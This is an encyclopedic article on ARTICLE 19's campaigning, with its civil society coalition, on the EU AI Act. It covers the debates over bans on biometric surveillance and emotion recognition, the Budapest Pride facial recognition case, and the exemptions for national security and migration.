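# ARTICLE 19's advocacy on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act

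## ARTICLE 19, its coalition partners and the making of the AI Act

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. The Act bans a short list of uses of AI, attaches conditions to a longer list and leaves most other systems alone. For three years governments, companies, police forces and campaign groups argued over which uses belonged on which list. ARTICLE 19, an international organisation that defends freedom of expression, campaigned partly in its own name and partly with a coalition of civil society groups coordinated by European Digital Rights (EDRi), a Brussels network of digital rights organisations.

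### Why a free-expression group took up AI

ARTICLE 19 was founded in 1987. According to its *Defending expression since 1987*, it grew out of a vision shared by J. Roderick MacArthur, Aryeh Neier and Martin Ennals, and its purpose was "to document censorship, to defeat the censors, and to help the censored". It is named after Article 19 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which protects the freedom to hold opinions and to seek, receive and impart information. The organisation has nine regional hubs around the world, according to its *About us*. In *Member in the Spotlight*, a 2023 interview with EDRi, ARTICLE 19 describes its first international campaign, which defended the novelist Salman Rushdie in 1989, and its work since 2014 with the bodies that set the internet's technical standards.

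ARTICLE 19 connects AI to free expression through anonymity. *When bodies become data* (2021), its policy on biometric technologies, meaning systems that measure faces, voices, gait and other bodily traits, set out the reasoning in April 2021, the month of the Commission's proposal. A camera network with facial recognition can identify anyone who walks past. People who join a demonstration or meet a reporter can then no longer count on anonymity, and some will stay away or keep quiet. Sources may avoid journalists, and activists may fear that the police will file them as "habitual protestors". Lawyers call this a chilling effect, because people speak and assemble less even though nobody has forbidden them to. ARTICLE 19 added that human rights bodies increasingly treat anonymity as part of free expression and privacy, so a state that removes it must show that doing so has a basis in law and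 is necessary and proportionate.

This argument relies mainly on the chilling effect, which is also its hardest part to measure. In the policy itself, ARTICLE 19 wrote that awareness of surveillance "might" keep people from assemblies. *Biometric technologies*, a short summary by ARTICLE 19, states without qualification that people who believe someone is watching them alter their behaviour. The cautious wording is safer, since lawmakers cannot tell from a change in behaviour under observation how many people will skip a protest because of a camera.

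ARTICLE 19 raised the same concern at the European Court of Human Rights. In its intervention in *Glukhin v. Russia*, ARTICLE 19 (2022) urged the judges to consider how governments can use facial recognition to suppress protest. The organisation reports that its advocacy on the AI Act drew on field research about the market for emotion recognition in China and about surveillance cameras in Myanmar after the military coup.

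### How the Act sorts AI systems by risk

Article 5 of the Act prohibits practices that lawmakers judged an unacceptable risk, such as social scoring, or rating people on their behaviour or personal traits and treating them worse as a result. Organisations may sell and use high-risk systems, the next tier down, under certain conditions. A system is high-risk if it serves as a safety component in a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a lift, or if its intended use appears in Annex III, a list of sensitive areas that includes employment and education. The provider, the party that develops the system or puts it on the market, must document it, keep records, allow for human oversight and meet standards of accuracy and security. The deployer, the party that uses the system (the "user" in the 2021 proposal), also has duties.

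For some systems, companies only have to disclose information, such as telling customers when they are talking to a chatbot. Everything else counts as minimal risk and faces no new obligations. Parliament and Council later added a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) explains that the Act regulates these models by their capabilities.

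Police may not use a form of facial recognition that lawmakers put in Article 5, the prohibited tier, but they may use one listed in Annex III, with paperwork and oversight. ARTICLE 19 spent much of its campaign trying to move particular technologies into the prohibited tier.

### From proposal to law

The Commission drafts EU legislation. The elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of member state ministers, each work out their own version. Negotiators from all three then settle the differences in meetings called trilogues, and Parliament and the Council must both approve the result.

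The Commission published its proposal on 21 April 2021. The Council agreed its position in December 2022 and added an exemption for national security. On 14 June 2023, Parliament voted by 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions, for a text with a much longer list of bans. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU ban for AI social-scoring and biometric profiling* (2023) sets out that list. Parliament's text came closer to what the coalition wanted than any other official version.

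Negotiators held trilogue meetings in June, July, September and October 2023 (European Parliament, 2023) and reached a deal in December. Parliament approved the final text on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. The Council approved it in May, and the Act entered into force on 1 August.

The Act's rules become binding in stages after its entry into force. The original prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025. The AI Omnibus, a 2026 amending regulation, postponed the rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028.

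### What the coalition published

The coalition set out its programme on 30 November 2021 in "An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights" (the 2021 joint statement). Statewatch's *EU: Artificial Intelligence Act must put human rights first* (2021) reproduces the full text. Its signatories wanted lawmakers to achieve nine goals:

1. risk categories that the EU can update as technology changes;
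2. bans on all systems that pose an unacceptable risk to fundamental rights;
3. duties for deployers of high-risk systems, above all a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), a written assessment before use of how a system may affect people's rights;
4. a public database showing who uses high-risk systems, where and for what;
5. rights to an explanation, a complaint and a remedy;
6. accessibility for people with disabilities;
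7. disclosure of the energy and other resources that AI consumes;
8. technical standards that stay out of political decisions;
9. an Act "that works for everyone", with properly funded enforcement and no exemption for the EU's own large databases.

Ten organisations drafted the statement: EDRi, Access Now, Panoptykon Foundation, epicenter.works, AlgorithmWatch, the European Disability Forum, Bits of Freedom, Fair Trials, the migrants' rights network PICUM and the consumer body ANEC. AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first* lists all ten. Statewatch's copy and EDRi's *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first* (2021) omit epicenter.works and have a double comma where its name should be. ARTICLE 19 signed the statement and is eighth on AlgorithmWatch's numbered list, but no copy lists it as a drafter.

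The number of signatories differs between published copies of the statement. AlgorithmWatch lists 115. Statewatch gives 115 in its introduction but 114 in the statement itself, possibly because the drafters didn't count EDRi. EDRi's announcement refers to EDRi "and 119" others but lists more than 120 names. Nine of those names, including Human Rights Watch, are missing from AlgorithmWatch's list, so organisations probably kept joining after publication. EDRi also noted that the statement was a baseline agreement and that some signatories held more specific and extensive positions. ARTICLE 19's signature therefore shows that it could accept the statement, but it may have wanted more.

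The next large statement came after the trilogues had begun. On 12 July 2023, EDRi's *Civil society calls on EU to protect people's rights* (2023) announced that 150 organisations were backing a shorter list of demands. The text, available as Amnesty International's *EU Trilogues*, calls in three parts for accountability and redress for affected people, limits on surveillance by police, migration and security authorities, and resistance to lobbying by large technology companies. Thirteen organisations drafted it, and ARTICLE 19 is again listed only as a signatory, at number 23. The list contains slightly fewer than 150 distinct groups, because the German association D64 appears twice and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) is listed as both a drafter and a signatory.

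On 3 April 2024 coalition members graded the final text against the same three sets of demands. Their joint analysis, AlgorithmWatch's *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024), lists eleven individual contributors, including Ilaria Fevola of ARTICLE 19, so the organisation did take part in writing this analysis.

### What ARTICLE 19 wrote and what it signed

EDRi, which coordinates the coalition, lists ARTICLE 19 as a member and Amnesty International as an observer in *Our Network*. ARTICLE 19 also belongs to Reclaim Your Face, the EDRi campaign against biometric mass surveillance. Membership can help a group reach lawmakers. In the MacArthur Foundation's *Defending Online Rights and Freedoms*, Dimitar Zagorski of Wikimedia Europe, another group in the network, describes getting meetings alongside EDRi that "individually wouldn't be possible".

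ARTICLE 19 responded to the proposal in its own name in spring 2021, welcoming the idea of prohibited practices and criticising the vague wording of the risk criteria. It responded again on the day of the final Parliament vote with *EU: AI Act passed in Parliament fails to ban harmful biometric technologies* (2024). When the Act entered into force, ARTICLE 19 (2024) published a further statement on behalf of itself and its coalition partners. Its website also hosts *Will you prohibit biometric mass surveillance in the AI Act* (2022), a coalition letter to members of the European Parliament. Biometric Update's *Privacy advocates urge EU to prohibit 'biometric mass surveillance' with AI Act* attributes the letter to EDRi and 52 other organisations.

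| Date | Document | ARTICLE 19's part |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Policy on biometric technologies | Author |
| Spring 2021 | Response to the Commission's proposal | Author |
| 30 November 2021 | 2021 joint statement | Signatory |
| May 2022 | Letter to members of Parliament | Host of the letter on its website |
| 12 July 2023 | Statement on the trilogues | Signatory |
| 13 March 2024 | Statement on Parliament's final vote | Author |
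| 3 April 2024 | Joint analysis of the final text | Contributor, through Ilaria Fevola |
| 1 August 2024 | Statement on entry into force | Publisher, speaking also for the coalition |

ARTICLE 19's statements on the proposal and the final vote are much narrower than the coalition's programme. They concentrate on biometric surveillance and emotion recognition (systems said to infer feelings from bodily data), and the later one includes a long complaint about the power of standards bodies. Neither discusses accessibility or energy use. In March 2024, ARTICLE 19 warned readers not to take its silence on other provisions as approval.

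### Did the campaign influence lawmakers?

The coalition believes its advocacy shaped the Act. EDRi's *From 'trustworthy AI' to curtailing harmful uses*, a review of its work before the proposal, reports that Commission staff credited civil society with the existence of Article 5. It notes that the Commission's earlier White Paper on AI contained no prohibitions, and that some of EDRi's phrases appeared in the draft law. According to the 2024 analysis, its contributors persuaded lawmakers to impose transparency duties on deployers and to require FRIAs. Reclaim Your Face reported that Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two members who steered the Act through Parliament, announced amendments for a wider ban on biometric identification after meeting the campaign.

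The claim about FRIAs is the easiest to check. The 2021 proposal did not require deployers to conduct them, the coalition asked for this requirement seven months later, and the adopted Act contains a weaker version. This sequence fits the claim but does not rule out the influence of others who advocated the same idea. EDRi's account of Article 5 is harder to assess because EDRi is reporting praise of itself from anonymous Commission staff. In Tudorache's case, the campaign itself gives part of the credit to his colleagues in other political groups. The prize that Reclaim Your Face (2024) celebrated is also weak support, because it came from the European arm of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, and the centre had signed the 2021 joint statement.

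There is little outside research on how civil society shaped the Act. Lisa Sophie Fenner of the University of Amsterdam noted the shortage of empirical work in an early abstract for her study of these groups, *Between Fundamental Rights and Existential Risks*. A later version (Fenner, 2026) described the space for civil society influence in EU governance as sparse, and the groups competing for it as divided between digital rights organisations and newer, US-based ones concerned with existential risk. The divide was not complete, since the Future of Life Institute, a US group known for its warnings about existential risk, signed the 2021 joint statement, though not the one of July 2023. A master's thesis at Leiden University by Lake (2026) found that the camps in the Commission's 2020 consultation cut across industry and civil society, which makes it harder still to credit one organisation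 with an outcome.

Some of the coalition's members thought their side had been outmatched. Simon, Day and colleagues wrote in *Packed with loopholes* that commercial lobbyists, police and security services had great influence on the Act and that rights groups did not. Disappointed campaigners have an obvious reason to say this, but it fits poorly with the coalition's accounts of its successes. The coalition probably helped put bans and deployers' duties on the agenda but had much less control over the exceptions that negotiators later added to them. None of this evidence shows how much ARTICLE 19 itself contributed. The clearest sign of its individual contribution is in the July 2023 statement, where the drafters linked to its report on emotion recognition.

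Lawmakers heard three competing views during the negotiations. ARTICLE 19 and its partners held that some uses of AI are incompatible with human rights, whatever the safeguards. Many governments and conservative politicians held that police and security services need these tools and that the law should supply the safeguards. In June 2023 the centre-right European People's Party made a late, unsuccessful attempt to allow real-time biometric tracking by police, as The European Conservative's *Biometric Surveillance Ban Upheld as EU Parliament Adopts AI Act* reported. But the December deal let police use live facial recognition to find trafficking victims, prevent terrorist attacks and arrest suspects in certain violent crimes, according to Truthout's *EU's AI Act Falls Short*. Companies and their advisers tended to see AI as a product like any other, and wanted the law to make it safe without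 driving its makers elsewhere. Claire Edwards, a partner at the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, told the Law Society of Ireland that the EU might one day lose access to some AI platforms because of the Act.

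## Should biometric surveillance and emotion recognition be banned outright?

ARTICLE 19 wanted the EU to ban remote biometric identification (RBI) in public places. RBI systems identify people, usually from a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing faces, gait or other bodily data with a database. Real-time RBI does this while people are in front of the camera, and post RBI does it later, from recordings. An airport gate that compares a traveller's face with their passport photo is not RBI, because it only checks that the traveller is who they claim to be.

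The Commission's 2021 proposal banned police from using real-time RBI in public places, with exceptions. The coalition letter that ARTICLE 19 hosted in May 2022 asked Parliament to delete those exceptions and extend the ban to post RBI and private operators. A year later Parliament went most of the way. According to EDRi's *European Parliament draws red line against biometric surveillance society* (2023), its text banned real-time RBI completely, and post RBI except by police with a judge's permission. The Council wanted even wider exceptions than the Commission. Article 5 of the adopted Act lets police use real-time RBI for three purposes:

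- searching for victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, and for missing persons;
- preventing an imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a terrorist attack;
- finding suspects in 16 categories of serious crime, if the maximum sentence is at least four years.

### ARTICLE 19's case for a full ban

The argument for a ban begins with the chilling effect on protest, since people may stay away if they expect cameras to identify them. Lawmakers acknowledged in recital 32, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, that real-time remote biometric identification can create "a feeling of constant surveillance" and discourage people from assembling. The two sides disagree about whether anything can justify that harm and whether the Act's ban covers enough of it.

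In a follow-up to its first response to the proposal, ARTICLE 19 criticized the distinction between real-time and post remote biometric identification (RBI). Both rely on the same infrastructure, so ARTICLE 19 thought it "virtually impossible" to hold the authorities to one purpose. The European Commission later accepted part of this argument in its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which are not binding on courts, writing that the devices are increasingly the same and that only timing separates the two uses.

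Limits can still work when equipment is shared. Police tap phones on the network everyone uses, and courts can still require warrants. But limits on what police may use the equipment for fail when nobody outside the police can find out what they searched for and when. The Act raises some concern here, because police register their RBI systems in a non-public section of the EU database. The ban also covers only the use of real-time RBI, so companies may still sell the equipment and cities may install it.

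ARTICLE 19 has a stronger point about the harm itself. With post RBI, authorities can combine footage with other data they hold and learn more about a person than they would from a live match. A protester who fears identification has little reason to care whether it takes a second or a week. Lawmakers treated real-time RBI more strictly because police acting on a live match have little time to check it. That explains the extra safeguards for live searches, but it does not make post RBI safe for protesters.

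The ban also leaves out private operators acting for their own purposes. It covers a stadium that scans visitors on police instructions, but not a shop that chooses to scan its customers. Supporters of the proposal replied that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already restricts such uses. ARTICLE 19 considered the GDPR's exceptions, such as "substantial public interest", too broad to stop them. In a later report on AI bans, ARTICLE 19 (2024) added that public bodies often adopt intrusive technologies after companies have made them normal in places like offices. Still, the free-expression argument is weaker for private operators than for the police, because a shop can turn someone away but cannot prosecute them for attending a protest.

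ARTICLE 19 argued that the exceptions for "strictly necessary" searches were so vague that police could invoke them at almost any time. This criticism applies better to the 2021 draft than to the final Act. EDRi complained that the draft would have let police use street cameras to look for smugglers of exotic plants. Lawmakers then shortened the list of crimes, although "environmental crime" is still on it. Police can also act on a "genuine and foreseeable" threat of a terrorist attack, which the Commission interprets as requiring sufficiently concrete circumstances. But the Commission leaves member states to define an imminent threat to life, within the limits of EU law.

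### The governments' case for exceptions

Governments that wanted exceptions could point to cases in which a complete ban might lead to a death. The Commission gives the example of a kidnapped child being moved by car. Police need the child's current location, and recordings may show only where the child has been. An officer with a photograph could lawfully stand at a station and look for the child's face, and a camera can check far more faces. A brief search seems a small intrusion compared with the danger to the child.

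The Act sets conditions on these searches. They remain fully banned in a member state unless it passes a law allowing them. Police must complete a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) and limit each search to a particular person, place and period. A court or an independent administrative authority must approve each search, and nobody may make a decision that harms a person based solely on a match from the system.

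These safeguards are substantial, but in urgent cases police may start without approval if they request it within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop and delete the data, but a demonstration may be over by then. EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* (2024) overstates this exception by claiming that urgency also excuses police from the FRIA. Article 5 only lets them register the system late.

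The promise that searches will be "targeted" is also less reassuring than it sounds. The Commission gives the example of a city festival with facial recognition cameras at the entrances. Police may not compare visitors with a general watchlist, but they may look for a man wanted for drug trafficking if they have his photograph and reason to believe he will attend. This rule reduces the number of people police can pick out, but the cameras scan every visitor in both cases.

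Governments have not shown how often live searches succeed where other methods fail. EDRi found no public evidence that these systems make people safer, and its guide cites London trials in which the systems were right about 19% of the time. Those trials ended in 2019, and the technology has improved since. ARTICLE 19's 2024 report advises campaigners not to rely on error rates, because a more accurate system would also be more effective for surveillance.

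The case for exceptions is therefore strongest for a short search for a person in immediate danger. It is weaker for suspects, since some of the 16 categories, such as drug trafficking, often involve no emergency. ARTICLE 19 could accept that searching for a kidnapped child is justified and still oppose the exception, arguing that a city equipped for that search can easily turn its cameras on a protest. Whether that risk outweighs the lives a search might save depends mostly on how much one trusts the authorities who control the system.

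### Emotion recognition

ARTICLE 19 separately calls for a ban on the design, development, deployment, sale, export and import of emotion recognition systems. It argues that the science behind them is weak and that they would intrude on people's private mental lives even if they worked.

The campaign drew on *Emotional Entanglement*, a 2021 study of China's emotion recognition market by Vidushi Marda and Shazeda Ahmed for ARTICLE 19. Using mostly Chinese-language sources, they examined 27 companies and the use of their products in policing, driving and education. Vendors offered police early warning of supposedly dangerous people, and schools a way to monitor pupils' attention. Marda and Ahmed concluded that the technology was inconsistent with human rights standards. Such research can show what companies sell and promise, but not how well the products work or how many people change their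 behaviour because of them.

The main evidence for the scientific objection comes from psychology. Many products assume that each basic emotion has its own facial expression, the same in everyone. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues reviewed the research and found that people scowl only about 30% of the time when they are angry. They also scowl when they are not angry, for example when concentrating. Software that equates a scowl with anger will miss most angry people and wrongly flag some calm ones.

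The same review found that people scowl in anger more often than chance would predict, so faces carry some information about emotion, though too little to judge an individual safely. This finding does not support ARTICLE 19's claim that "by definition, these systems do not work". The argument that the systems are intrusive would hold even if the software improved. It is most persuasive when people cannot refuse, as with a pupil in class or a suspect in custody, and much weaker when an adult chooses to use such a tool, perhaps to help with communication.

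Lawmakers accepted much of this reasoning but limited the ban. In recital 44, they described emotion recognition as unreliable and pointed to the imbalance of power at work and in education. Article 5 bans it in those two settings, except for medical or safety reasons. Most other uses are high-risk, and deployers must usually tell people about them. The Act does not count systems that detect tiredness in drivers as emotion recognition, because fatigue is a physical state.

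EDRi called it incoherent to accept that the science behind emotion recognition is poor but ban the technology only in certain sectors. That criticism is fair, at least when applied to police use, since the police have as much power over a suspect as an employer has over an employee. Parliament's 2023 text would have extended the ban to police and border authorities.

### What Article 5 bans and what it leaves out

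On the day of Parliament's final vote in March 2024, ARTICLE 19 welcomed the bans on predictive policing and social scoring but criticised those on remote biometric identification and emotion recognition. All four bans are partial.

| Practice | ARTICLE 19's position | What the Act does |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time RBI in public places | Full ban, including private operators | Bans use for law enforcement, with three exceptions that each country may adopt, narrow or reject |
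| Post RBI in public places | Full ban | Permits it as high-risk, with outside approval for some police searches |
| Emotion recognition | Full ban | Bans it at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Biometric categorisation | No acceptable use | Bans systems that infer certain sensitive traits |
| Crime prediction | Ban on predictive policing | Bans predictions about individuals that rely solely on profiling or personality traits |
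| Social scoring | Ban | Bans scores that lead to disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated context |

Companies that break these rules face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to *Chapter II*, an online guide to Article 5. The AI Omnibus has since added bans, including one on "nudifier" tools, which create fake nude images of real people.

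ARTICLE 19 overstated the ban when it wrote that the Act "explicitly prohibits" predictive policing. Police may not use AI to rate a person's risk of offending based "solely" on a profile, but they may use it to support an officer's assessment of verifiable facts linked to a crime. The Commission also says the ban does not cover predictions about locations. A system that sends more patrols to a particular neighbourhood therefore remains legal, even though residents may experience it as predictive policing.

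Biometric categorisation systems sort people into groups by their bodily features. The Act bans those that try to work out a person's race, political opinions, union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sexual orientation or sex life. EDRi's guide points out that this list omits gender, health and disability. The Act also allows police and others to label lawfully acquired images, for example by eye or hair colour. ARTICLE 19 saw "no redeeming qualities" in categorisation, but the Commission gives some plausible uses. A developer may need to label faces by ethnic group to check that a system works equally well for each group, and police may sort images of child abuse to identify victims.

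Article 26(10) of the AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), sets the rules for post RBI. Police who search recordings for a particular suspect or convicted person must get approval from a court or an administrative authority, beforehand or within 48 hours. Every search must be linked to a crime, a threat of one or a missing person. However, police need no approval for the first identification of a potential suspect from objective facts about an offence, which covers one of the most obvious uses, putting a name to an unknown face on a recording. The article has no list of serious crimes like the one for real-time RBI. Because post RBI is high-risk under Annex III, the AI Omnibus's delay covers these rules too.

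### Facial recognition at Budapest Pride

A Hungarian law soon tested the distinction between real-time and post RBI. On 18 March 2025, Hungary's parliament banned demonstrations that depict or promote homosexuality, including Budapest Pride, and made attendance an infraction (a petty offence) punishable by a fine. It also allowed police to use facial recognition for all infractions, when previously they could use it only for those that carried a custodial sentence.

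According to EDRi's *Legal analysis*, the police can identify someone by connecting to the system of the Hungarian Institute for Forensic Sciences and submitting a still image, which EDRi believes they take from their own video of the march. The system converts the face into a biometric template, a mathematical description of its features, and compares it with a register built from identity cards, passports and driving licences. It returns codes for the five closest matches, and the police decide which of them, if any, is the suspect. The institute's standard procedure requires two experts to confirm a match independently, but this automatic version does not.

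A Commission spokesperson told Euronews (2025) that the legality of the Hungarian plan would depend on whether police used the software in real time or afterwards. Under the Commission's guidelines, identification counts as post RBI at least when the person has probably left the place by then. Police would therefore be using real-time RBI if they identified marchers during the parade, and post RBI if they worked through the footage a week later. Using still images would not necessarily avoid the ban, since the Commission considers that an officer who secretly photographs someone and immediately searches a database may be breaking it.

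EDRi went further and argued that the Hungarian law itself violated Article 5, because it permitted near-instant identification without requiring a delay. This argument is weak because Article 5 bans the use of real-time RBI, and EDRi was still asking the police to confirm that they could connect to the system during a protest. Its argument about the exceptions was stronger. Attending a banned march is not among the 16 categories of crime, so live identification of marchers would be illegal. To the possible objection that the ban does not cover infractions, EDRi answered that Hungarian law treats data processing for infractions as law enforcement, and that organising a banned march is a crime carrying up to a year in prison.

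The case bears out ARTICLE 19's warning about post RBI. A fine that arrives a week later can deter protesters too, yet Article 5 does not forbid police to identify marchers after the event, and the safeguards in Article 26(10) did not yet apply. Other EU law did apply, and Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through Parliament with Tudorache, told Euronews that using facial recognition at the march would clearly breach the GDPR.

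Campaign groups urged the Commission to begin infringement proceedings, its legal procedure against member states, according to Biometric Update's *Hungary law permitting live facial recognition at outlawed Pride event challenged*. Police banned the 2025 march, but it drew a record crowd, which the organisers put at 350,000 to 400,000, according to Czene (2026) in *A rendőrség feltehetőleg a kormányváltás miatt nem tiltotta meg a Budapest Pride-ot*. The threat of identification did not prevent a large turnout and may even have drawn people out in protest, but the size of the crowd does not show how many others stayed at home.

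Hungarians voted out Viktor Orbán's government in April 2026. That month the EU's Court of Justice ruled against the child protection clause behind the Pride ban, and police allowed the march in June. HVG's *Civil szervezetek kérik a kormánytól és a parlamenttől a Pride megtartását ellehetetlenítő* (2026) reported that the facial recognition rule was still in force. Six organisations asked the new government to repeal it and to consult the public on which offences justify the technology. Meduza's *Hungary’s parliament removes Viktor Orbán-era LGBTQ ‘propaganda’ restrictions* (2026) reported that parliament removed the restrictions on LGBTQ content from the child protection law in October. The facial recognition rules are in separate laws, and it is unclear whether parliament has changed them.

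### The campaign for national bans

Since the Act lets member states adopt stricter rules on remote biometric identification (RBI), campaigners have turned to national parliaments. In *The future of our fight against biometric mass surveillance*, the Reclaim Your Face campaign said it aimed to keep the Act's exceptions out of national law. EDRi's guide provides draft wording for a complete ban on RBI and names Austria and Germany as the most likely supporters. Before the Act was adopted, Austria objected that the exceptions for real-time RBI went too far. AlgorithmWatch's petition *Pride With Pride! Stop Mass Surveillance at Pride, Stop Face Recognition Now* cites Hungary as a reason for every member state to ban RBI completely.

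Hungary also shows the limits of this strategy. A government that wants to identify protesters will not ban the tools for doing so, and a new majority can repeal an existing ban. Some American cities have reversed their bans on facial recognition, according to ARTICLE 19's own 2024 report.

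## Should police, border and national security uses be exempt?

The Commission's 2021 proposal did not cover AI "developed or used exclusively for military purposes", as quoted in ECNL's *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)* (2022). It also exempted AI already part of the EU's large migration databases when the rules took effect. Governments wanted broader exemptions, and a compromise text from Slovenia's Council presidency in late 2021 added one for national security, which the Council kept in its December 2022 position. The national security exemption had been under discussion for two years when Parliament agreed to it late in the trilogues, although Simon and colleagues wrote that it was introduced at that stage.

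### Why governments wanted national security left out

Governments defended the national security exemption by citing Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. Recital 24 of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) repeats this argument and also cites the "operational needs" of security work. For military AI, it describes international law as the better framework for decisions about lethal force.

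The practical argument for an exemption is that if an intelligence service had to describe its tools to a regulator, it would create a record that a foreign service could steal. A target who learns which cameras feed a face-matching system can also avoid them. The AI Act is largely a product safety law, and many of the authorities that enforce it have little experience of judging secret operations. Governments could reasonably argue that national courts, parliaments and specialised oversight bodies are better placed to judge them. Iwańska, Skoric and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an AI Act that serves people and society*, concluded that no member state had firmly opposed the exclusion.

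The coalition accepted that national security can justify exceptions, but its 2024 analysis, published by AlgorithmWatch, argued that they should be assessed case by case under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Otherwise a government could call a network of facial recognition cameras a security measure and skip every safeguard in the Act, including the FRIA. The analysis also found no clear national procedures for checking whether a claimed threat is real. It concluded that such a broad exemption "is not justified under EU treaties" and contradicts the case law of the EU's Court of Justice.

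### What the Court decided in 2020

The main judgments date from 6 October 2020 and concern communications data. In *Privacy International*, the Court examined a British law that made telecoms companies hand over bulk data about their customers' communications to the intelligence agencies. *La Quadrature du Net* dealt with French and Belgian laws that made companies store such data. The Court rejected governments' argument that a national security purpose alone takes a measure outside EU law.

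In *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, a legal scholar who signed the coalition's December 2023 letter, explains that the Court treats purely governmental activity as outside EU law, but not laws that impose duties on private companies in a field EU law covers. The Court then weighed the measures much as the coalition wanted. It rejected the bulk transfers to British agencies, but allowed states to order general data retention for a limited time if they face a serious threat that is genuine and present or foreseeable, and if a court or independent body can review the order.

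These judgments undermine the claim that Article 4(2) required a blanket exclusion, but they do not show that the treaties forbade one. The Court was interpreting privacy legislation that already regulated telecoms companies, whereas the AI Act excludes national security "regardless of the type of entity" involved, so the exclusion covers private contractors as well as intelligence services. The Charter binds member states only when they implement EU law, and a state that uses AI outside the Act's scope is not implementing the Act.

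Vogiatzoglou writes that the exclusion "arguably" conflicts with the Court's case law, which would override the Act. That is possible, but EU lawmakers usually have wide freedom to decide what a law covers, and leaving intelligence tools unregulated does not authorise their use. The coalition was right that the Court rejects automatic exemptions from existing law, but the coalition's claim that the treaties ruled out this exclusion is much less certain.

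The 2020 judgments matter more where other EU law still applies. If an intelligence service uses personal data that telecoms companies or police originally collected, EU data protection law and the Charter can apply. The European Convention on Human Rights also covers national security. Simon and colleagues' phrase "rights-free zone" is therefore too strong. But people usually have to know about surveillance before they can challenge it. Data protection law and the Convention also lack the Act's detailed rules on testing and documenting AI.

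### The letters of September and December 2023

The coalition wrote to the negotiators twice that autumn and winter. EDRi coordinated the September statement, according to Statewatch's *Police AI needs strict limits and controls, warn civil society organisations*. The copy in Amnesty International's *EU policymakers* lists 115 organisations and individuals, but not ARTICLE 19. ARTICLE 19 probably did not disagree with the statement, since it had signed the July one, which made similar demands.

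The September statement is the more useful document because its annex goes through the draft article by article. Its signatories asked lawmakers to:

- delete the national security exclusion and the exemption for migration databases;
- make police and migration authorities register high-risk systems publicly, like other public bodies;
- ban AI that profiles individual migrants as risks, and predictive tools used to stop people from migrating;
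- ban the export of systems that are illegal in the EU.

ARTICLE 19 signed the open letter of 8 December 2023, sent during the final negotiation. The copy on ARTICLE 19's website lists 60 organisations and 26 experts, while Amnesty International's *NGOs and experts warn AI Act negotiators* (2023) lists 70 and 34, presumably because more signed later. The signatories accused member states of "extremist demands" and warned against blanket national security exemptions, exports of banned systems, and secrecy for police and migration authorities. All three are in the final Act in some form. The signatories called police AI tools ineffective without citing evidence, and they did not address the argument that some operations need secrecy.

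ARTICLE 19 wrote less about these issues in its own name. It did not mention national security in its March 2024 statement on the final vote. In August 2024, on behalf of itself and its partners, it called for the removal of blanket national security exemptions, better protection for migrants and an end to exports of AI that violates rights.

### What police and border authorities can keep secret

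The Council initially wanted greater secrecy around police AI, while Parliament wanted the public database to include systems used by public bodies, as Computer Weekly's *Civil society groups call on EU to put human rights at centre* reported. The final Act requires public bodies to register the high-risk systems they use. But Article 49(4) puts systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control in a secure section of the database that only the Commission and certain national authorities can access, according to the European Commission's *Article 49*.

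These entries also leave out the system's operating logic and instructions for use, an omission that Iwańska and colleagues expect to make supervision harder. Police and migration authorities need not publish summaries of their FRIAs either. Article 49(4) includes information about real-world tests, so Iwańska and colleagues went too far in claiming that these authorities need not register such tests at all.

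Deployers must normally tell people when a high-risk system is used in decisions about them. For police use, however, member states can restrict people's right to be told under the EU's directive on data protection in law enforcement, so those affected might not hear about the system directly.

Secrecy is easy to defend for some of this information, since a detailed account of how a face-matching tool works could help a suspect evade it. It is much harder to justify hiding the fact that a police force has such a tool. Lawmakers could have required authorities to publish their name, the product and its general purpose, and kept the technical details for regulators. Instead, journalists and campaigners must rely on procurement records and freedom of information requests, as they did before the Act. This is a serious loss for an organisation that defends the right to seek information, and it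 probably affects far more systems than the national security exclusion does.

### Migration and exports

The coalition's 2024 analysis found that none of the Act's bans "meaningfully apply" to migration, which is nearly right. The ban on emotion recognition covers only work and education, so border guards may use AI lie detectors as high-risk systems. In recital 19, the European Parliament and Council wrote that publicly accessible spaces should not include border control, so the ban on live facial recognition does not cover checkpoints. The remaining bans can apply in extreme cases. According to the European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management*, a system that uses nationality to rank visa applicants by their predicted risk of overstaying is high-risk. It becomes illegal only if it amounts to something like general social scoring.

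The #ProtectNotSurveil coalition's *A dangerous precedent* (2024) criticised the high-risk list for omitting biometric identification, fingerprint scanners and tools for forecasting migration. ARTICLE 19 is not a listed member of this separate coalition. The European Commission's examples partly address this criticism by treating live facial recognition at border crossings as high-risk, along with drones and surveillance towers that alert patrols to people approaching. The September statement had called for drones to be listed. Forecasts based on aggregate data remain off the list, even though authorities could use them to decide where to stop people.

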